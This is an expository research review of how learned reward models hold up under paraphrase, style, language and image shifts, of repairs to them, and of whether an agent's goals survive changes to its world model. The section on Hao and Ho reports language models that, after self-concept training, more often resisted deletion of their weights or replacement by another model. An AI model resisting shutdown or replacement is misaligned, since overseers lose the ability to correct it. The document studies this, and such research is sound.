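Training reduces the average of −log P over the recorded choices. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the data cannot determine how good an answer is in absolute terms.

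According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), developers mainly use these scores to filter training data, to pick the highest-scoring of n generated answers (best-of-n sampling), and to train language models to earn high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is a standard step in building chatbots, so reward models are probably the most widely used learned rewards.

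*RewardBench* (2024) was the first common test for language-model reward models. It has 2,985 questions on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

### Rewording and reformatting

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these questions and answers in 28 ways and tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of late 2024. Some changes were trivial, such as extra spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise or targeted one subject, such as code. The table gives the accuracy of three models before and after six of the changes. Each model's starting accuracy varies from change to change because some changes apply only to certain subjects.

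| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8B | Skywork-Reward, 27B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 85% → 82% | 93% → 92% |
| Typing errors | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Other answer's code added at the end | 93% → 15% | 80% → 49% | 99% → 49% |

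The look-alike characters come from other alphabets. A person sees the same text as before, but the model receives different input, much as an agent does when an engineer changes its sensor.

The maths result has a different cause. In the original test, every correct solution put its final number in a box and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading, so correctness and the box always went together, as the coin and the corner did. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell but stayed well above 50%, so these models were not judging by format alone.

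The change in the last row is the most artificial. Code placed after a function's final "return" never runs, so adding it doesn't change what either program does. But each answer then contains the text of both programs, and the 8B model chose the wrong answer 85% of the time.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from a few paraphrases that changed the meaning of the text, since a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. Still, the changes also affected the ranking of the models. Of the seven that output scores, the most accurate one on the original text lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

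Reward models for robots can also be sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) kept the robot's behaviour fixed and paraphrased the description of its task. Many general vision-language models gave different rewards as a result. Lee and colleagues' two RoboReward models were considerably more stable, which suggests that training on robot rewards improves stability more than model size alone does.

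### Style against substance

Paraphrasing usually alters both answers in a pair, but RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, can change the style of just one. It has three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in Markdown with headings, lists and bold type. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "Normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones.

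*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 88% accuracy on Easy, 74% on Normal and 46% on Hard, where style and correctness conflicted. The Hard average is slightly worse than guessing. The Tulu 3 reward model was the most extreme, falling from 92% on Easy to 34% on Hard. Adding a few polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered another model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

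The preference data partly explain this. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. A longer answer can contain more useful information, but in RM-Bench's Hard pairs the longer answer is wrong.

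A developer can look for the same fault in individual training pairs. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a neutral style, leaves the other answer unchanged, and measures how much the gap between their scores changes. If the gap reverses sign, the reward model's preference depended on style.

### New questions and subjects

Malik and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,865 questions, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. But most of the new items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right answer out of four 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The change in format alone could explain much of the drop.

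Comparing scores across the benchmark's subjects is more informative. The 27B Skywork model from the table above scored 96.9% on safety but 37.5% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The best model overall, a newer one with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models to find the source of these differences. Preference data mattered for some subjects. One dataset helped with safety and staying on topic, and another helped with factual accuracy. In maths, the underlying language model mattered far more. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths, beat Llama-based reward models ten times their size. So a reward model's performance in a new subject depends heavily on what its underlying language model had already learned.

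### New languages

Reward models often work well after a change of language, even though it replaces nearly every word of the input. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve a language model's output in another. They tested summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. For the summaries they used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, so the study tested re-optimisation as well as scoring.

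People who spoke the target language preferred the new output to the same model's output before this step in up to about 70% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. With an automatic judge, the average was 58.8% for best-of-n summaries over all 30 pairs of different languages. Translating the preference data and training a new reward model on the translation did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

A reward model trained in another language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the target language. The researchers suggest that a reward model can learn to favour particular words, and that a language model writing in another language rarely uses those words and so can't exploit the error. Their evidence is weak, because simple word counts predicted 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged its own language, only slightly more than the 63% when it judged another.

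*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English scored higher on average than those trained on the target language.

### From text to images by merging weights

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, gave a text-only reward model the ability to judge answers about images, without any further training. They combined it with a vision-language model descended from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. If θ₀ stands for the ancestor's weights, the basic recipe is

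θ = θ₀ + λ(θ_vision − θ₀) + λ(θ_reward − θ₀).

Each bracket holds the changes that one kind of training made to the ancestor, and λ sets how much of those changes to keep. The merged model takes its image encoder from the vision-language model and its final scoring layer from the reward model.

VL-RewardBench pairs a good and a bad answer to a question about an image. The best merged model scored 59.7% on it. The text reward model had scored 38.9% and the vision-language model 42.9%, both worse than guessing. The merged model's accuracy fell to 44.5% without the image, so it used the image to judge the answers.

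The improvement is modest, since 59.7% is only about ten points better than guessing. On one set of harder exam-style questions, merging barely helped, and removing the images raised the score slightly. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the merged reward.

### What the successful transfers share

In both kinds of transfer, pretraining had already connected the old and new descriptions. A multilingual language model learns to represent a Spanish sentence and its English translation in similar ways, so a scoring layer trained on one can work on the other. The vision-language model had learned to convert images into codes that its language model could use. Merging also depends on a shared pretrained starting point, because weights from unrelated training runs generally don't correspond to each other. The robots with different bodies had no shared starting point, so researchers had to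 learn a correspondence map.

These successes conflict with the failures under rewording less than they may seem to, because the tests used different standards. The language tests required a reward model to improve on a language model's unfiltered output, whereas *reWordBench* measured any drop in accuracy. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 91% to 75% still picks the better answer most of the time, which may be enough to produce that improvement.

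### Repairs

One repair trains the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Wu and colleagues used a dataset in which each answer y has a human score s, and had a language model write a paraphrase ỹ of each answer. They then minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term of the training loss fits the human scores, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. On difficult chat questions, the average drop in accuracy across all the changes shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The drop also shrank for changes that the model had not trained on. But more than half of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the original questions, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

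The repaired reward model also selected better answers than an ordinary reward model did in up to 59% of comparisons, as judged by a language model.

Sun and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal features while it is scoring, so they don't have to retrain it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method has three steps:

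1. Generate 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text.
2. Find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the Markdown.
3. Set those features to zero whenever the model scores an answer.

A cruder version subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's activity. This also removed information about content, and overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%.

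Wang and colleagues change the weight of each training pair. They estimate how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They use these estimates to calculate weights that should raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy, and retrain the model. A finer version sets separate targets for five subject categories. The table compares both repairs on RM-Bench.

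| Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, average of six models | 88.1% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 73.1% | 46.2% → 53.5% | 69.5% → 69.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, three targets | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 66.9% → 66.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, fifteen targets | 87.6% → 82.0% | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.4% → 52.6% | 66.9% → 68.6% |

Accuracy on Normal barely changed in any row. The repairs made the models rely less on style but did not make them much better at judging content. The results for reweighting may overstate its benefit, because both the targets and the test came from RM-Bench. On *RewardBench 2*, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% with three targets and to 73.1% with fifteen.

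Both repairs carried over to related models. The training weights calculated on a 9B Gemma model also worked for the 2B and 27B versions, and partly for a Llama model. Features found in one Llama-based reward model raised accuracy on Hard in five others. The Tulu 3 model gained 28 points on Hard, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%, so it had probably used some of those features to judge content.

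### Training on ties

Another way to weaken a misleading cue is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that cue. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties to add. Most of its experiments use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for an answer depends on how much more likely training has made that answer.

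A coin toss decides which answer in a tie counts as the winner. If m is the difference between the two rewards and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), the expected loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the difference m between the two rewards is 0, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2, so training on the tie pushes the rewards together. A tie whose answers already have equal rewards has no effect, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest differences. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this is the best choice when only the rewards are known.

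The method was tested on synthetic data with a simple linear reward and on a language model with 1 billion parameters. In one language task, the model recommended hotels, and details such as lobby size tended to correlate with the better hotel but did not affect its value. In the other, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones. The table gives accuracy on new data in which such cues carried no information.

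| Task | No ties | Random ties | Chosen ties | Ties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 71.0% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 100 |
| Hotels | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 500 |
| Emojis | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 500 |

Adding ties slightly lowers accuracy when the cue still works. Adding all 500 available ties to the synthetic data lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 86.0% to 84.2%, and adding all 2,000 in the emoji task lowered it from 96.1% to 92.6%.

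Models sometimes became more accurate while still using the cue. When Moya and colleagues added ties to an already trained emoji model instead of training a new one, accuracy on the neutral data rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but removing the emojis from an answer changed its reward more than before.

Unlike with diverse-hypothesis methods, someone also has to know what the cue is in order to make the ties.

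### Accurate scores and re-optimisation

These audits cover reward models of the size that developers use, but most measure only how well the models rank existing answers. Malik and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts performance in use and found that it did for best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

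Using 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation gave a different result. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good language models. But some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results, because they descended from a different version of Llama than the model in training. Results also suffered when the questions used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between *RewardBench* scores and results after RLHF among the top reward models of the time.

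Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the language model already gives, but reinforcement learning can shift the model towards answers that the reward model overrates, as happened in Tien and colleagues' simulators. A fix to the reward model that improves its accuracy on RM-Bench may therefore fail to improve a language model trained with it.

The audits also mostly use descriptions and concepts that appeared in the underlying language model's pretraining data, such as Spanish, Markdown and typing errors. *reWordBench* includes one comparison with a less familiar input. It encodes the question by shifting every letter along the alphabet by either 13 places, a common cipher on the internet, or 2 places, which is rare. Accuracy fell sharply with both ciphers. For Skywork-Critic 70B, it fell from 95% to 86% with the 13-place shift and to 80% with the 2-place shift, and none of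 the ten models did better with the 2-place shift than with the 13-place one. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because the published example of the 2-place prompt wrongly describes the shift as 13 places.

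## What the experiments can show about ontological crises

The audits of reward models changed the text but not the reward model, whereas an ontological crisis starts with a change in the agent's own model of the world.

### De Blanc's two maps

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal from an old model to a new one without anyone specifying which states correspond. Each model has a set of hidden states, a table of transition probabilities for each action, and a table of the sensor readings to expect in each state. The procedure searches for a map φ from new states to old ones and a second map from old states to new ones. Either map may return probabilities instead of a single state. To score a pair of maps, the procedure translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does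 the same in the other direction and also compares the predicted sensor readings. The search adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch. The old utility function U then gives a new state x the value U(φ(x)), averaged over the probabilities in φ.

In the corridor example, the search found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the five-place corridor to the ends of the four-place one and divided the middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, as intended. If the goal were instead graded, with the four old places worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, this map would make the five new ones worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which are unevenly spaced. Equal steps of 0.75 seem just as reasonable, but the procedure does not favour them.

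Among the learned correspondence maps, dynamics cycle-consistency is the most similar to de Blanc's method. Both compare translating before a prediction with translating after it. The robot experiments used such maps to transfer policies, whereas de Blanc transfers the goal itself. De Blanc's agent also keeps its old sensors and motors, so it gets the same "right end" signal before and after the change. That signal rules out a mirror-image map, just as a label would. De Blanc leaves new sensors or motors to later work.

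*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) uses a related method to translate between the embeddings of different text models. It trains the translators so that sending an embedding to the other model's space and back returns it to where it started. De Blanc's criterion doesn't require this, but the old states still return to themselves at least 85% of the time. The middle place of the new corridor does so only 28% of the time, because five places can't all stay distinct when mapped to four states.

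De Blanc's φ, like the robots' maps, must assign every new state to an old state or a mixture of old states, even if the new state has no real counterpart. De Blanc expects good matches because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. This resemblance is plausible for two corridors, but much less so for classical and quantum physics.

### Four conditions for a direct test

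A direct test of whether a goal survives an ontological crisis would have to meet four conditions:

1. The change happens in the agent's own model, as a result of learning.
2. Some term in the old goal has no exact counterpart in the new model.
3. Nobody supplies the right translation, whether as labels, matched pairs or new rewards.
4. The agent can act on its own answer, since re-optimisation exposes errors that a comparison of scores would miss.

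The nearest approaches are recent, and come from agents that keep learning and from language models trained to hold new beliefs.

### Agents whose world model keeps learning

Some agents plan with a learned world model. An encoder turns observations into a code, a predictor estimates how actions change the code, and a reward head estimates the reward from the code. If the encoder keeps learning, the reward head's input for the same observation changes.

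The simplest precaution is to freeze the encoder. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) let only the predictor keep learning after training. They changed the dynamics of four simulated environments in eight ways, for example by delaying the agent's actions. Over 500 episodes without rewards, the predictor's error fell by 83% on average. The best planning scores averaged 0.68, compared with 0.27 for an agent with a frozen predictor. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) also updates only the dynamics model. These agents revise their predictions while the representation that defines their goal stays fixed. The precaution works as long as that representation can capture everything that matters in the new environment.

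Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested agents whose state representation does change. The agents learned small grid tasks one after another while the whole world model kept training. In one test, Nijjer froze the actor, the network that chooses actions, once it had mastered the first task. After the agent trained on a second task, the frozen actor scored between 0 and 0.07 on the first, because the representation it relied on had changed.

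A reward head that trained along with the encoder did far better. Nijjer kept all past experience in a buffer and continued to train both on it. After four tasks, the reward head still separated successes from failures about as sharply on the task that the actor always forgot as when the agent had just learned it. It was also good enough to optimise against. With the world model frozen and no new experience, the actor recovered the lost skill in all three runs by imitating the imagined attempts that the reward head scored highest. Standard reinforcement learning on the same imagined data failed in all three, so here too poor task performance could come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

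The reward head kept up with changes in the code because the buffer stored old observations with their rewards. Whenever the code changed, training on the buffer taught the head to match the new codes for those observations to the same rewards. This served as a translation between the old and new codes, but only for situations like those the agent had already met. Nijjer did not test a frozen reward head. The frozen actor's collapse suggests that one would fail too, though it might last longer because a reward head has fewer distinctions to make.

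A language model's internal representations can also shift without training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replays role-playing and jailbreak conversations to a model and tracks an internal direction that separates true answers from false ones. The direction kept its meaning for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. A reward head that relied on this direction would have started to favour false answers on that subject. The reversal might reflect the role the model was playing rather than a lasting change in its picture of the world.

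### Language models with a new idea of "I"

A change of belief can alter what a preference is about. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on answers that defined "I" as one of five things: the model's weights, the running process, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The answers explained when that thing would cease to exist, but Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a preference or value judgement. Each trained model then decided whether to approve changes to itself.

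Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before training. Learning the other definitions of self raised resistance to the matching change by 8 to 52 points. Resistance to the other changes mostly fell. The models that identified with their weights also approved replacement by an identical copy more often (74%, up from 47% before training) and replacement by an unrelated model less often (18%, down from 58%).

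One explanation is that the models already tended to protect themselves, and training changed what that tendency applied to. If so, a value survived a change in the meaning of one of its terms. But the definitions used phrases such as "You end when", and endings usually sound bad, so the training may have created part of the preference. Hao and Ho also told the models exactly what "I" meant, so the models had little to translate. All the choices were hypothetical, and each model had one training run per definition.

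### The designs compared

The table sets these designs and the earlier ones against the four conditions.

| Design | Change in the agent's own model | Goal term without exact counterpart | No translation supplied | Agent acts on its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's corridor | No, written by hand | No | Yes, but sensors and motors stay the same | No |
| Learned reward reused in a changed maze or ant | No | No | None needed | Yes |
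| State abstraction reused in a new task | No | No | No, new rewards | Yes |
| Learned maps between robots | No | No, in nearly all tests | No, pairs, shared tasks, known actions or rewards | Yes, mostly with an old policy |
| Reward from a shared image encoder | No | No | Partly, through training on both kinds of image or similar ones | Yes |
| Symbolic goal with a new detector | No | No | No, labels, rewards or a pretrained model | Yes |
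| Coin or cheese moved after training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cautious planner meeting unknown lava | No | No, but lava has no old value | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers trained to disagree | No | No | Partly, a person chooses | No |
| Two learned rewards in CoinRun | No | No | Partly, one choice by a person | Yes |
| Reward models given altered text | No | No | Mostly, through pretraining | Seldom |
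| Predictor updated behind a frozen encoder | Predictions only | No | None needed | Yes |
| Whole world model retrained with a buffer | Yes | No | No, stored rewards | Yes |
| Language model with a new idea of "I" | Yes, by training on definitions | Partly, "I" has several candidates | No, the definitions | No |

None of these designs meets all four conditions. Designs meet the second least often, because experimenters want to know whether a method worked and so choose changes where they can recognise the right answer.

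### The case for small tests

Armstrong and colleagues see their CoinRun result as a first step and write that the method "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation". Armstrong gives a more careful argument in an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He places a car in a new colour and a revolution in physics at opposite ends of one continuum, and argues that researchers can use simple cases to build a theory of how to extend concepts along it. He thinks that this theory, rather than success with images, would have to justify trusting the same method with a powerful AI.

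One result from the image work shows what such theory-building might look like. Suppose each training image has one digit above another, and both are 0 or both are 1. Every stroke of either digit predicts the label as well as the whole digit does, so there are hundreds of predictive features, though people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. Which features are worth separating depends on the new, unlabelled images. Images of a 0 above a 1 make it worth separating top from bottom, while images that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another make it worth separating left from right. Armstrong says this role of unlabelled data became clear only through the experiments.

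The lesson probably applies beyond digits, but it concerns features that stop occurring together while each still exists. When someone moves the coin, the coin and the wall are both still there. In de Blanc's quantum example, the atoms themselves disappear from the model, and recombining coins and walls cannot reproduce that. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raises a similar doubt, that aligning a far more capable system could require lessons not found in image classification.

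### Do capable models share concepts?

A more optimistic position is that capable models come to share concepts because they describe the same world. If so, an agent's improved model should still contain something close to what its designers meant. The best-known version is the 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text.

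World models provide some evidence that predictors trained on different representations converge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained the same kind of predictor on top of seven different frozen image encoders. During training, most of the predictors' internal codes became more similar to those of a reference model. For several pairs, a small adapter could join part of one predictor to part of another and preserve planning performance. The exception was a predictor built on ResNet, an older type of image network. Low ability does not fully explain why its code stayed different, because in one maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the models that did converge.

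How much convergence researchers find depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that wide networks can look similar by chance on many standard measures, and that picking the most similar pair of layers favours deep networks. They corrected for this by shuffling which items the two networks' codes referred to and measuring the similarity that remained. Most of the trend in overall similarity then disappeared, but two networks still tended to place the same items close to a given item, though at different distances.

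*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement is not only local. The paper connects all the items in each network's code by the shortest possible tree of links and counts the links that two networks share. This agreement also grows with capability after the correction. Agreement about distances is much weaker, but the paper's tests of it are strict. For example, a shared link whose length differs by 10% between the two networks gets a weight of exp(−|log 1.1| / τ), which is 0.91 at the most tolerant setting shown (τ = 1) and 0.00007 at the middle one (τ = 0.01).

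A reward that scores a situation like its nearest labelled examples could work across networks that agree on which situations are neighbours. The reward learned from videos of different bodies was a squared distance to a goal code, which is more fragile because it depends on distances as well as on which situations are neighbours.

Similar codes may also lead to different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model appeared to settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Untrained networks averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a high score need not reflect anything learned. Gröger and colleagues found this similarity measure unreliable, so the drop between early and late layers is more informative than either number alone. *The Concept of Representation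 in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity between codes does not by itself establish what they represent.

The larger problem is that most of this evidence compares the wrong pair of models. The hypothesis predicts that two capable models will resemble each other, but in an ontological crisis one agent moves from a weaker model to a stronger one. If similarity grows with capability, those two should be less alike than two capable models would be. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since predictors were generally less like the reference model early in training.

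*Natural Latents* (2025) offers a theory of when concepts should carry over, deriving conditions under which variables in one model are guaranteed to translate into variables in another. In the exact case with two observations, the shared variable must be computable from either one alone and must account for everything the two have in common. If two cameras both show perfectly whether a door is open and otherwise vary independently, "door open" qualifies. If each camera is wrong 10% of the time, no variable qualifies exactly. According to the paper, even approximate ones do not always exist, so the theory does not guarantee that a particular goal will have a translation.

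### Is there a right translation to find?

Sceptics doubt that small tests show much, because a goal can be translated into a new representation in more than one way. The carbon-13 diamonds were one example. Armstrong gives another in the AXRP interview. The everyday idea of temperature corresponds to two scientific ones, the physicist's quantity and the neuroscience of feeling hot or cold. An agent that has to keep people warm could follow either, and the two conflict for someone shivering with a fever. A method passes a small test by extending the goal as the experimenters would. This shows that the method's assumptions match theirs in that case, but not what it would do where the experimenters disagree or have no opinion.

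Filan illustrates the problem with a bank balance. Every observation so far fits "high is good", but it also fits "high is good until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then low is good". A cautious agent cannot combine the two, because they are opposites after that point. Armstrong replies that prediction has the same problem, since the past also fits the theory that gravity reverses tomorrow, and people sensibly ignore such theories. A goal might as easily double in strength as reverse, so arbitrary changes tend to cancel. With an 80% weight on no change, 10% on a reversal and 10% on a doubling, the average is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the goal keeps its direction. With equal weights on no change and a reversal, the average is 0. The result depends on the weights, which Armstrong would base on simplicity and on people's views about how their values should develop.

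The comparison with prediction is helpful, but the observations that eventually contradict a wrong forecast have no equivalent for a wrongly translated goal. Unless somebody objects, the agent can pursue that goal indefinitely. As with the safety gridworlds, failing a small test is therefore more informative than passing one.

### Values in the division itself

There is a philosophical argument against an assumption behind all these tests, that a goal is contained in the reward function and the state representation only describes the world. How people divide up their options depends partly on language, habit and earlier commitments, not only on what they now want. Someone who has stopped dieting may still sort every menu into light and heavy dishes. That division affects what they order, because they never compare the dishes in other ways. On this view, the division is part of what they value,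 so replacing it would change their values even if every reward stayed the same.

If this is right, a perfect φ would not guarantee that an agent's values survive. An agent that acquires new distinctions starts to weigh options it used to treat as one, and a test that checks only the carried-over rewards would miss the change. One could reply that a poor division is just a mistake, which the agent should correct by its own standards. That reply works well when a designer fixes the reward first and derives the states from it, as with goal-based "telic" states. It is less convincing for agents that also learn their codes by predicting images or text, because those codes contain distinctions that did not come from any reward.

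### A test that would meet the conditions

A suitable test could use a simulated world of small particles that an agent sees through a fixed camera. In the first phase the world is cold, so the particles stay together in solid lumps. The agent learns a world model and a reward head, with a reward of 1 for each of three particular lumps inside a marked zone. In the second phase the world warms up, so lumps merge, split and exchange particles, and the agent has to revise its model to predict them. It receives no more rewards or labels, but it may keep its recordings and reward estimates from the first phase.

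"The same lump" then has no exact counterpart. It could mean the original particles, whatever lump has developed continuously from the old one, or an equal amount of material. The three readings agree throughout the cold phase. The agent would have to choose one reading or a compromise, and retrain its policy on the result. Experimenters could compare methods for this step, such as freezing the reward head, refitting it to the old recordings, using de Blanc's two maps, and training rewards that disagree.

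Scoring is harder than usual because there is no single right answer. The experimenters could write a hidden performance function for each reading of the goal before the test and see which the agent's behaviour satisfies. Behaviour that fits none, such as guarding the place where the lumps used to be, would count as a failure. They could also vary the evidence about what the goal was for. If earlier tasks had used the lumps as fuel, for example, a good method should favour the reading based on the amount of material.

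The test would need three controls. In the first, the lumps would stay solid but change colour, to show whether a method can translate a goal when an exact counterpart exists. In the second, the experimenters would train agents directly on each hidden function, to show how much of a low score comes from the learning algorithm. The third would confirm that the agent's code had changed, for instance by checking whether the frozen reward head still works on the old recordings.
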